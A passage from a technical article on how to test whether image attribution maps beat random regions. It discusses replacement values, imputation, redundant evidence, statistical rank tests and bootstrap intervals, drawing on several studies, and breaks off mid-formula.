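Grad-CAM's score hardly depends on the replacement, ranging from 0.323 to 0.347, while the random score varies far more. As a result, Grad-CAM's margin over random is 0.008 with black, 0.077 with white, 0.153 with the lowest value and 0.176 with attention masking. If a paper reported only Grad-CAM's scores, readers would not know that Grad-CAM was indistinguishable from chance in the black test.

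Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods perform about as well as random masking when a fixed intensity replaces the removed pixels, probably because of distribution shift. Their results support this for black. But with white, the 95% confidence intervals for Grad-CAM (0.314 to 0.350) and random masking (0.383 to 0.435) are well apart, as are those for Gradient Attention Rollout and random masking. When the replacement is the lowest value, even the interval for HiResCAM, the weakest method in the table, doesn't overlap the one for random masking. White is as far from zero as black, so distance from the normal range can't be the whole explanation.

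The scores with black patches run from 0.346 to 0.358, which may be close to a floor. If the first few black patches make the model give the same output for every scan, the confidence averaged over the three classes would be 1/3, because the three class probabilities sum to one. Every removal order would then have an area slightly above 0.333. This would explain why neither the maps nor the random order stands out, though Poolpol and colleagues don't test the explanation.

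Under attention masking, random insertion scored 0.505 and random deletion scored 0.512, so the chance level for the difference between a map's insertion and deletion areas is close to zero.

The study covers one model and 116 test scans, only 57% of which the model classified correctly. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map can be faithful to an inaccurate model, so low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, but it does limit how far the result applies to stronger classifiers. Replacing pixels with black may harm another network less, and a tester can find out only by running the random order on that network.

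### When the outline reveals the class

A replacement can also leak information by showing which pixels the map selected for removal. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and the tester paints over it. The painted patch is on the same side as the object was, so a network retrained on such images can give the right answer from the patch alone.

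One experiment on CIFAR-10 tested how much masks alone reveal about an image's class. A network was trained only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels an attribution method had selected. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and X′ the altered image. Then:

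I(C; X′) = I(C; X′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′)

The left side is all the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add if the altered image were already known. When a flat colour replaces the removed pixels, the mask is plainly visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the whole second term distorts the result.

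I(C; M) is zero for a random mask drawn independently of the image. When a flat colour replaces the removed pixels, the random baseline therefore measures only the remaining pixels, while the map's result also includes the leak. In ROAR, the leak keeps the retrained networks' accuracy high, which makes the map look worse. Even a faithful map can then score worse than the random baseline, which may be one reason Hooker and colleagues' gradient maps did. If the tester removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, high accuracy counts in the map's favour, so the same leak exaggerates its advantage over the baseline.

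Rong and colleagues' answer is ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It hides the outline by estimating each removed pixel from its neighbours:

1. Write an equation for each removed pixel that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights sum to 1.
2. Insert the known values of all the pixels that remain.
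3. Solve the equations together, because removed pixels next to each other depend on one another.
4. Add a little random noise, so that a network can't detect the removed pixels from their exact averages.
5. Run the original model on the result, without retraining it.

A small network trained to spot the removed pixels made almost no errors when they were replaced with a flat colour, and many more when they were replaced using "noisy linear imputation". Imputation also made the test results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and then by removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a flat colour and retraining, and 0.61 with imputation. Imputation also made the rankings with and without retraining much more alike, with a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring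 pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the computing time by about 99%.

Agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right, since two tests can share a bias. Imputation biases the comparison with a random baseline. When a tester removes a random 10% of pixels, 43% of the removed pixels still have all eight neighbours, and imputation restores most of them well. If the tester removes a solid block instead, imputation can only fill the gap with a smooth surface. The random control therefore causes too small a drop, which inflates the margin of any smooth map over it.

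The bias works the other way when the tester keeps the top pixels and imputes the rest. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports the average class probability on a small transformer, ViT-S/16, over 100 images:

| Pixels kept | 10% kept | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 58.8% | 81.3% |
| Scattered random pixels | 51.6% | 66.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 33.7% |

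When 10% of pixels are kept, scattered random pixels do far better than Integrated Gradients. About one pixel remains in every 3 × 3 block, so imputation produces something like a photograph shrunk to a third of its width and enlarged again. The paper therefore calls the scattered mask the best case for this imputation. A box kept in the centre probably covers much of the subject, but imputation has to fill in the rest of the scene using only the colours at the box's edge.

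If the scattered mask is taken as chance level, Integrated Gradients appears much worse than chance at 10% and better at 20%. The result at 10% may have more to do with how easily an even scatter can be interpolated than with the map. On the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, Integrated Gradients beat the scattered mask at 10% as well, by 47.1% to 43.9%.

### Why the best map changes with the replacement

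Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and a range of replacements for the removed pixels. How the methods ranked on the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement. They show that this can happen even in a linear model, where the output is a constant plus the sum of each pixel's value x times its weight w.

In a linear model, setting a pixel with value x and weight w to zero changes the output by wx. The best deletion order therefore ranks pixels by wx, which is the attribution Integrated Gradients gives. If the tester instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by w/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value. The order then depends only on the weights, and Picard and colleagues name plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad as optimal. Under their definition, though, the noise is never negative, so it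 raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The output would fall fastest if the tester started with the most negative weights.

Comparing with random doesn't solve this. Take two pixels:

| | Weight | Value | Change when set to zero | Average change with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Pixel B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Random choice | – | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |

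If maps are scored by the size of the change in the model's output, a map that ranks pixel B first beats the random baseline when removed pixels are set to zero but loses to it when noise is added to them, even with the same model, map and region size. Setting a pixel to zero measures how much its present value contributes to the output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to a change in that value.

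Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more reliable. On average, 80% of an insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from the training data. Most of a deletion score came from early steps, when the image was closer to the training data. They suggest that insertion rewards whichever map brings the image close to the training data fastest, almost regardless of the replacement.

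One proposed replacement is an image designed for the particular network. Starting from the average strength of fine and coarse patterns in the training images, an optimiser rearranges those patterns until the features entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The resulting image should give the model no evidence for any class. It removed more information than existing replacements at a given distance from the training data.

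The remedy has limits. The optimiser may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge, and each network needs its own image. The optimiser also works on the complete image, while a deletion test pastes in only part of it, and that part may not be neutral beside what remains of the original photograph. Because the replacement image varies from place to place, an attributed region and a random region elsewhere receive different fills. The random comparison is therefore still necessary, preferably over many positions.

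### Is one replacement for every method fair?

Using the same replacement for every map and every random region cancels only the bias from damage that the regions share. Damage that depends on a region's shape still biases the comparison, because attribution methods produce regions of different shapes.

Suppose a smooth map and a grainy map each find the same amount of evidence, and the tester removes equal areas. Black damages scattered pixels more than a solid region, while linear imputation largely restores them. The drops in probability might be:

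| Removed region | Black | Linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth map | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Grainy map | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Random solid region | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Filling the removed pixels with black ranks the grainy map above the smooth one, but imputing them reverses the order, even though the tester treated both maps the same way. Using scattered pixels as the only control doesn't help, because subtracting the same number from both maps' scores doesn't change their order.

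Giving each map a random control of its own shape fixes the comparison when black replaces the removed pixels, and both margins become 0.25. Under imputation, the smooth map's margin is still 0.25, but the grainy map's is only 0.08. Imputation puts back evidence that was removed using the grainy map, so the score drops less. A matched control can't correct for this because it only subtracts the damage that a replacement adds.

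A tester can therefore learn more by using two replacements that fail in different ways, such as a flat colour and linear imputation, each with its own matched random regions. If the map beats random under both, the damage from a visible hole or the ease of filling one in probably doesn't explain the result. If the map wins under only one, the tester should name that replacement when reporting the result, since switching between blur and mean colour reversed the result of a test on forged images.

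## When random regions do as well as the explanation

A map may tie with random regions whatever replaces the removed pixels. The obvious conclusion is that the map is poor, but four other causes produce the same result. The image may contain a second copy of the evidence. The evidence may be so widely spread that no region matters much more than another. The model may hardly react to the image, or the score may fail to register differences that exist. Each cause has a check that helps to tell it from the others:

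| Cause of the tie | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive model | Compare the output on the original image with the output on an image made entirely of replacement pixels | The outputs are almost equal, and removing random regions hardly changes them |
| Insensitive score | Test a region that must matter, such as the only object on a plain background | That region ties with random too |
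| Poor map | Run other maps through the same test, or search for the region that causes the largest drop | Another region clearly beats random |
| Redundant evidence | Remove the attributed region together with its likely duplicate, then show the attributed region alone | Only the joint removal causes a large drop, and the region alone restores the prediction |
| Widespread evidence | Show random regions of the same area and shape alone | They restore the prediction about as well as the attributed region does |

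An unresponsive model or an insensitive score would make every map tie with random regions, so it makes sense to rule those out first. The causes can also occur together.

### Forged photographs and two detectors

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. They wanted a map that could serve as evidence when a shop rejected a photograph, so they tested 15 attribution methods against three controls that don't use the model: a random map, a blob in the centre and a Sobel edge map. They blurred patches in six steps, starting with the highest-scoring, until the whole image was blurred, and recorded the average drop in the detector's raw score.

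Their acceptance rule requires a map to beat the best model-blind control, with the entire 95% confidence interval for the margin above zero. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

They applied the test to two detectors. The real and generated photographs were originally in different file formats. For the early detector, they re-encoded only the generated photographs, and the model learned to recognise traces of the re-encoding. It classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real. For the final detector, they gave both groups the same last encoding.

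This table gives some of the margins over random, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Map | Early detector, 100 edited photographs | Final detector, 200 edited photographs | Final detector, 60 generated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre control | 0.03 (−0.50 to 0.55) | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge control | 0.22 (−0.08 to 0.61) | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
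| RISE | −0.06 (−0.47 to 0.32) | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | −0.18 (−0.57 to 0.23) | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.13) | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Grad-CAM | −0.17 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |

Occlusion blurs one patch at a time and scores it by how far the output falls.

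With the early detector, no map beat the random map on edited photographs. With the final detector, 12 of the 15 attribution methods beat it on edited photographs, and eight did on fully generated ones. The centre and edge controls never beat it.

Kuturin and colleagues attribute the early tie to a raw score that stayed negative, meaning "real", on nearly every edited photograph. If removing the whole picture barely changes a model's output, no removal order can do much better than another. Their protocol therefore flags cases where the outputs on the original and the fully altered image are too close. A tester should also remove a few random regions, because those two outputs could match by coincidence while outputs on partly altered images differ.

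The confidence intervals suggest that an unresponsive model isn't the whole explanation. A detector that ignored the image would give margins close to zero with narrow intervals. The interval for occlusion was 0.80 wide on the early detector, about ten times as wide as for edited photographs on the final detector. So the early detector's score did change, but not consistently in the map's favour. Some of the extra width may also come from raw scores on a larger scale. The final detector missed most edits too, recognising only 75 of 200, yet most maps still beat random regions on it. Testing detected and missed photographs separately would show how much the misses affect the results.

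The researchers also applied their rule more leniently than its wording suggests. They used the random map as the control for every removal test, but the centre control scored slightly higher on edited photographs. Two of the 12 successful maps beat the random map by 0.045 and 0.051. They would beat the centre control by only 0.008 and 0.014, and neither would be likely to pass because that control has a wide interval. The intervals in this run are also somewhat too narrow because it resampled photographs rather than the scenes they came from.

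On generated photographs, blurring the centre lowered the detector's score less than blurring random patches. Kuturin and colleagues describe the evidence of AI generation as a statistical trace spread over the frame, which gives little reason to expect the centre to matter most. However, a spread-out trace would explain equal drops better than a smaller drop from blurring the centre. The shape of the blurred area may account for the remaining difference, since the random control blurs patches all over the picture while the centre control blurs a single disc. The interval also barely excludes zero, so it is uncertain whether the centre did worse at all.

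All these results used blur as the replacement. On the early detector, the researchers also replaced pixels with the mean colour in 120 edited photographs. The average margin over random rose from −0.755 under blur to 2.359 for a method that removes one superpixel at a time, and from −0.761 to 1.412 for the centre control. But no map's margin was distinguishable from zero under either replacement. With the mean colour, the superpixel method beat random on only 53 of the 120 photographs and its median margin was −0.077, so a few extreme values produced the large positive average.

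The reversal is good evidence that the averages were unstable on the early detector, but it does little to show that mean colour favours these maps. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the final detector. The final detector's results may favour occlusion, which also uses blur to make its maps.

### When the map is at fault

The Grad-CAM map itself is the likely cause of its tie with random regions on the final detector. Its margin over random on edited photographs was 0.006, while 12 other maps beat random on the same detector, photographs and score. The detector therefore does respond, and the test can register a good region. Two methods related to Grad-CAM also failed to beat random.

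This result applies to one implementation of Grad-CAM. The method was designed for convolutional networks, but the detector uses a transformer. Kuturin and colleagues note that adapting Grad-CAM involves choices, such as which layer to use, that greatly change the map.

A software fault can also make a sound method produce a poor map. In the same project, a transformer method called Chefer relevance returned zero for every pixel of every image. The method needs gradients of the attention weights, but the software computed the weights it reported separately from those it used to produce the output, so the gradients didn't exist. If a tester had ranked the pixels anyway, the removal order would have depended only on how the program broke ties. The researchers rejected blank maps automatically. A tester who doesn't should at least count how many maps are blank and how many pixels share the same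 score.

If no other map beats random, the tester can search for a better region directly, for example by sliding a square across the image and recording the drop at every position, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for single units. If covering one position causes a much larger drop than covering the attributed region, the map has missed it. The search will always find some position with an above-average drop, so the tester should confirm the result with a different replacement.

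As in the video study, agreement with an outline can't replace the removal test. One method in the forgery study beat random in the removal test on both sets of photographs but agreed less with the outlines of the edits than a random map did (0.138 against 0.170, where 1 is perfect). The centre control scored 0.462 on that measure but never passed the removal test.

### Two wheels, either of which is enough

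Suppose an image is divided into 20 equal pieces. Two pieces contain one wheel each, and the other 18 contain no evidence. A classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.95 if at least one wheel is visible and 0.10 if neither is. A map correctly highlights one wheel.

Deleting the highlighted wheel leaves the other one, so the probability stays at 0.95. Deleting any random region also leaves at least one wheel, so the map scores exactly the same as the random baseline.

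Inserting the highlighted wheel into an empty image raises the model's score to 0.95. A random piece contains a wheel only 2 times in 20, and the score is 0.10 when it doesn't, so random insertion gives 0.10 + 0.85 × 2/20 = 0.185 on average. The insertion margin, which is the difference between these two scores, is 0.765.

Full curves give a less tidy result. A random order needs 14 deletions on average to remove both wheels and seven insertions to restore at least one. Each step by which a map beats these numbers adds 0.85/20 to its margin:

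| Order given by the map | Deletion margin | Insertion margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both wheels first | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| One wheel first, the other at a random place | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| One wheel first, the other last | −0.26 | 0.26 |

All three maps do equally well at insertion, but their deletion scores differ because deletion depends on where each map ranks the duplicate. In the last row, the two margins cancel, so a combined score of insertion minus deletion would be exactly at chance, even though the map identified a wheel that was enough for the prediction.

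A tester can look for a duplicate by removing two regions together. In the example, removing either wheel alone causes no drop, but removing both causes a drop of 0.85. The tester could remove the attributed region, make a new map of the altered image and remove that map's top region too. The comparison should use pairs of random regions with the same shapes, because two holes usually do more damage than one.

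The reverse happens when the classifier needs *both* wheels. Deleting one lowers the probability to 0.10, but inserting only one does not raise it at all, so the highlighted wheel beats random pieces at deletion and ties with them at insertion.

### Masks that beat random at insertion and lose at deletion

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) reported a result much like the last row of the wheel table. Its method searches for a small set of pixels that is enough for the model to predict a given label. During the search, it fills the rest of the picture with pixels from another image. The search does not reward choosing pixels whose removal lowers the prediction.

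They tested it on a convolutional network with CIFAR-10, with and without a penalty that makes the mask smoother:

| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area on grey (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Smooth mask | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Mask without smoothing | 0.59 | 0.92 |

In tests by Gupta and colleagues, every map scored worse than the random baseline on deletion and better on insertion. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.45 for the random baseline and 0.45 to 0.50 for their masks. They concluded that deletion gave little information on these datasets.

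A more specific interpretation is that the image contains redundant evidence. A small part of the image could be enough for the prediction, and so could much of what remains after that part is removed. A mask that ranks one sufficient patch first and ignores the duplicates would then do well at insertion and badly at deletion.

A high insertion area may not mean that the visible pixels held real evidence for a label. In one test, researchers made a mask for the label "frog" on a photograph of a bird. The model gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 on the full picture, but the insertion area for "frog" was 0.71. The arrangement of visible and grey pixels had apparently created evidence that the full picture didn't contain.

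A "soundness" score measures this problem. It is roughly the model's probability for a label on the full image divided by the insertion area for that label, capped at 1. In a photograph of a desk, the model gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13. One mask raised the insertion area for that label to 0.29, so its soundness was 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing penalty raised average soundness from 0.17 to 0.39 and only modestly lowered the insertion results for the right label.

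A tester who uses optimised masks should also make one for a wrong label before taking a high insertion area as a sign of redundancy. If that mask also produces a high insertion area, the score may come from the pattern of gaps found by the search. Ordinary gradient maps are less prone to this problem because computing them doesn't involve searching for a pattern that passes the test.

A map's shape can produce the same combination of results without any information about the model. On Imagenette, a Gaussian blob in the centre scored 0.74 at insertion, compared with 0.45 for random. At deletion it scored 0.66, worse than random and every attribution method in the comparison. Gupta and colleagues attribute the blob's good insertion score to objects being centred in the photographs, since the score fell to 0.62 when they used corners of the photographs instead.

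However, the random insertion score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.35, so the blob's margin over random barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.27. The blob's solid shape probably explains much of its advantage, although some objects may have been large enough to reach the middle of the corner crops. The insertion check for redundancy therefore needs solid random regions. Otherwise, a map could pass just by being smooth.

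### Evidence across a whole leaf

When the evidence is spread across an object, almost any part of the object is enough to identify it. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) give this explanation in *AgroVisNet* for a result on leaf photographs. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise 12 healthy and diseased conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd, then tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images.

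On the insertion test, the two maps scored 0.932 and 0.925, and a random order scored 0.902. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the maps scored 0.356 and 0.340, and the random order scored 0.225. Mandal and colleagues write that deletion didn't separate the maps from the random order, but the maps scored worse than the random order by more than 0.11. On insertion, they scored better by at most 0.03.

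They argue that removing a compact area leaves plenty of useful texture, because the leaf fills most of the frame and signs of disease cover much of the leaf. This could explain the loss to random regions as well as a tie, since scattered removal disturbs texture across the whole leaf.

The random order may also have won at deletion because this network classifies noisy images poorly. Random insertion and random deletion would have had nearly equal areas if both tests had used the same replacement and covered the whole image. Their areas were 0.902 and 0.225, so the deletion test probably used a harsher replacement than the blurred image from which insertion began. A scatter of harshly replaced pixels resembles noise. In a separate robustness test, the network's accuracy stayed above 90% at the fourth of five blur levels but fell to 20.16% under the strongest noise.

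Deleting solid random regions would help to separate the two explanations. If the evidence is spread across the leaf, deleting those regions should weaken the prediction about as much as deleting the highlighted ones. The tester could also show the network one piece of leaf at a time. If the evidence is spread out, highlighted and random pieces of the same size should restore the prediction about equally.

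The small insertion margins could mean that the evidence is spread widely across the image, or that the fully blurred leaf already gives a high probability, which leaves every insertion order little room to improve. Running the model once on the blurred image would show whether the starting probability is high.

Mandal and colleagues also darkened each image according to its map and found that confidence fell by 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. Because Grad-CAM's maps are broader, they take its smaller drop as support for the view that the evidence is spread over the leaf. But a broader map leaves more of the image visible, so confidence would tend to fall less anyway.

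### Scores that rank dummy maps highly

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness scores in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They compared nine attribution methods with three dummy maps (random values, a centred Gaussian and a Sobel edge map) on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third. They expected a good faithfulness score to rank the dummy maps last.

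None of the six faithfulness scores did so consistently. On ResNet-50, the random map ranked well on deletion and on Selectivity, a similar test that removes patches. On a score that checks whether the prediction rises as the tester adds increasingly important pixels, the Gaussian came first or last depending on the dataset. On VGG-16, all methods had nearly the same average rank.

The expectation is too strict for the Gaussian and the edge map, which may happen to cover the pixels the model uses. A high rank for the random map is harder to explain this way. It suggests either that the attribution methods did badly or that removing scattered pixels or patches did damage that improved the score.

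Stassin and colleagues also tried black, white, random and uniform replacement values and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Some correlations were below 0.2 for deletion, while all were above 0.85 for Selectivity. Yet Selectivity ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, so a score can give stable rankings and still fail to penalise a map that contains no information.

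A more direct test is to use an image where the answer is known. The tester places one object on a plain background, checks that the model recognises it and that the background alone gives a low probability, and then compares the object with random regions of the same size and shape. If the object doesn't do better than the random regions, the score or the replacement is at fault. In the breast MRI study, for example, black patches brought every removal order close to the same score. A score that passes this test may still fail on a cluttered photograph.

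Later work has made the negative results from 2022 and 2023 look less general. In the MRI study, the result depended on the replacement, and in the forgery study it depended on the detector. Kuturin and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Skliarov and colleagues in which several methods beat a random baseline on photographs of objects, even after a correction for multiple tests. These experiments used other models and images, so they don't show whether the ties found by Gupta and colleagues or Stassin and colleagues would disappear under better conditions. But they make it hard to conclude from those ties that attribution maps or deletion tests fail in general.

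### Falling below random late in the curve

A map can also beat random at first and lose to it once much of the image is gone. Over a whole curve, the gain and the loss may cancel:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.3875 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.3875 |

The areas are equal, but the map has a margin of 0.30 when a quarter of the pixels have been removed. A tester who reported only the area would miss that margin.

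If the effects of pixels simply added up and the map ranked them correctly, its curve could never rise above the average random curve, because the pixels removed so far would always hold at least as much evidence as the same number of random pixels. A crossing therefore means that at least one of these assumptions is false.

One likely cause is the shape of what remains. The early filters of many convolutional networks respond to small windows, often 3 × 3 pixels. A window survives random removal only if all nine of its pixels do, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁹ when the tester removes a share p. A solid region spoils only the windows inside it and along its edge. For a 224 × 224 image, the share of intact windows is:

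| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One solid square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 89% |
| 25% | 8% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 48% |

Deleting half the pixels at random damages almost every window. Deleting the half that a smooth map ranks highest removes the car but leaves the road and the parked cars behind it intact, so the model may still give "car" a fair probability. The map's deletion curve is then above the random one, even though the map correctly identified the most important region. Imputation weakens this effect because it mostly repairs scattered gaps.

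The lower part of a map's ranking can also be unreliable. Grad-CAM gives many pixels a score of zero, so their order depends on the software. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues saw odd horizontal lines in some of their masks because many pixels tied for the top score and the software selected among them in its default order. Breaking ties at random removes the lines, but the map still doesn't rank the tied pixels.

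Plotting the margin at each step shows where the curves cross. If the map also falls below solid random regions, the scatter of removed pixels can't explain the loss, and the map's lower ranks are the most likely cause. If the map falls below only the scattered control, the late loss probably comes from the damage that scattered removal does. The tester can then report the margin at points where only a small share of the image has been removed, provided they chose those points before seeing the curves.

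## How many random regions to draw and how to test the difference

Whether a map beats random can depend on which random region the tester draws. In a photograph of a car on an empty road, one draw may cover a wheel and the next only asphalt. The same map may lose to the first region and beat the second by a wide margin.

### One draw from a wide distribution

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) measures how much single random draws can vary in a related test on a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The draws are sets of attention heads rather than image regions. Attention heads are small units of a transformer that control which parts of the input the model draws information from. Researchers look for heads that attend to the part of the image a question is about, then interfere with those heads to check whether they matter.

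Kadir and Sonntag tried 12 ways of choosing 100 attention heads. For each, they drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads from every layer. The model saw four photographs in a grid and had to pick the right one. The researchers forced the chosen heads to attend to the right photograph, then to a wrong one, and recorded the difference in the probability of the right answer, averaged over 400 questions.

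Single random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The 12 discovered sets scored from −0.30 to +0.17, and none did significantly better than its own random sets. With only one random set as the baseline, the same discovered heads could have looked excellent or useless, depending on which set was drawn. Two earlier studies of such heads, by Gandikota and Bau and by Park and colleagues, each used a single random draw.

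The result applies to a very strong form of steering, and a pilot suggests that several discovered sets may beat random ones when the steering is weaker. The spread of random scores also depends on the test. When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped the heads from attending to the image, the random sets scored close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. One draw would have been nearly as good as 250 in that test, but a tester would have to draw several to find that out.

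### Ranking one region among many

For a single image, the tester can draw R random regions, remove each in turn, and count how many lower the prediction at least as much as the attributed region does. If that number is b, the rank test gives

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The added ones include the attributed region in the group being ranked. If it were drawn by the same random rule as the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(R + 1). The lowest possible p is therefore 0.5 with one draw, 0.05 with 19, and about 0.004 with 250.

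Suppose removing the attributed region lowers the probability of "car" by 0.50, and 19 random regions of the same size and shape give these drops:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31, 0.42, 0.58

Only the last random drop is at least 0.50, so b is 1 and p is 2/20 = 0.10. The random drops average 0.15, so the margin is 0.35. A tester who drew only one of these regions could have reported a margin as low as −0.08 or as high as 0.48.

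A low p-value from few draws is imprecise. If 5% of all possible random regions did at least as much damage as the attributed one, 19 draws would include none of them 38% of the time. With 250 draws, this would almost never happen.

The formula also assumes that the procedure for drawing random regions could have produced the attributed region. Randomly scattered pixels almost never form a solid block, so if a block ranks first among scattered controls, the low p-value may reflect only its shape. Preventing random regions from overlapping the attributed region also makes the test approximate, because the attributed region's location then restricts where they can go.

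### Paired margins over a set of images

One image is little evidence about an attribution method, so the tester repeats the test on many images and calculates a margin for each. Pairing the two drops within an image matters because some images lose their prediction easily whatever the tester removes. Take ten images with these margins, starting with the car:

0.35, 0.42, 0.10, −0.05, 0.28, 0.03, 0.51, 0.15, −0.12, 0.23

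The mean margin is 0.19. To estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap, the tester draws ten margins from this list at random, allowing repeats, takes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those means runs from about 0.07 to 0.31. This interval excludes zero, which is evidence that the map beats random regions on images like these. But bootstrap intervals from so few images tend to be too narrow, so a real test should use far more.

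Near-duplicate images make the interval too narrow. If the four images with margins of 0.28, 0.35, 0.42 and 0.51 all show the same car in the same street, together they provide little more information than one image. Averaging them into a single margin leaves seven scenes with a mean margin of 0.10. Resampling those scenes gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.23, which includes zero.

Kuturin and colleagues used 368 edited photographs from only 217 scenes, so the photographs weren't all independent. Resampling scenes instead of photographs widened their intervals by 4.8% to 63.7% but didn't change the ranking of the maps.

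### The average, the spread and the best of many

The 19 random regions in the car photograph support three different comparisons:

| Compared with | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The average random region | Margin of 0.35 | Does the attributed region matter more than random regions do on average? |
| The spread of random regions | p = 0.10 | How unusual would this drop be for a random region? |
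| The best of the 19 | Margin of −0.08 | Did the map miss a region that matters more? |

Comparing a discovered set with the average of the random sets can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with the individual random sets. One of Kadir and Sonntag's discovered sets scored 0.173 in the steering test (95% interval 0.130 to 0.216), while its 20 random sets averaged −0.086 (interval −0.176 to 0.003). The intervals don't overlap, so the discovered set clearly beat the average. But the second interval describes the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of the individual sets. Those had a standard deviation of about 0.19, and two of them scored at least as high as the discovered set, which gives a p-value of 3/21, or 0.14.

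For a claim about an attribution method over many images, the average margin is usually the relevant figure. Showing that a particular region drove a single prediction also requires the spread of the drops from random regions, since many random regions in that image may produce an above-average drop.

The best random region is a harder standard than chance, and it gets harder as the tester draws more regions. An attributed region that beats 98% of all possible regions would still lose to the best of 19 draws about a third of the time, and to the best of 250 more than 99% of the time. Picking the best region also requires running the model on every candidate, which is a search for important regions and therefore an attribution method itself. The best random region is still useful for estimating how much a map missed. In the car photograph, the map's region produced a drop of 0.50, when a drop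 of at least 0.58 was possible.

A thorough search may find regions that exploit the test. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised maps directly for the insertion test. On convolutional networks, these maps had the highest insertion scores in the comparison, but they were fragmented and noisy. When Zhang and McMillan switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, about 80% of the insertion score remained. The networks were apparently producing the same prediction from the optimised images through other channels.

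### Fresh draws, fixed orders and computing cost

Kadir and Sonntag used each random set of heads for all 400 questions, so averaging over more questions couldn't remove the peculiarities of that set. A tester working with images can draw new regions for every image, so that lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel. Reusing one region for every image would cause the same problem. A region that happened to lie in the centre, for example, would be an unusually strong control on most photographs.

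In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) drew 100 random pixel orders, applied the same 100 to each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and used the average as their baseline. In their plots, the confidence interval for the random baseline is visible, while those for the attribution maps are almost too narrow to see. The baseline's interval is probably wider because they reused the orders, and adding images doesn't reduce the variation between orders.

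With fresh draws, the number needed depends on what the tester wants to estimate. Write σ for the standard deviation of random drops within an image, τ for the standard deviation of the true margins between images, and n for the number of images. If σ is about the same in every image, the standard error of the mean margin is

SE = √[(τ² + σ²/R) / n]

For a single-step test with τ = 0.20 and σ = 0.15, this gives:

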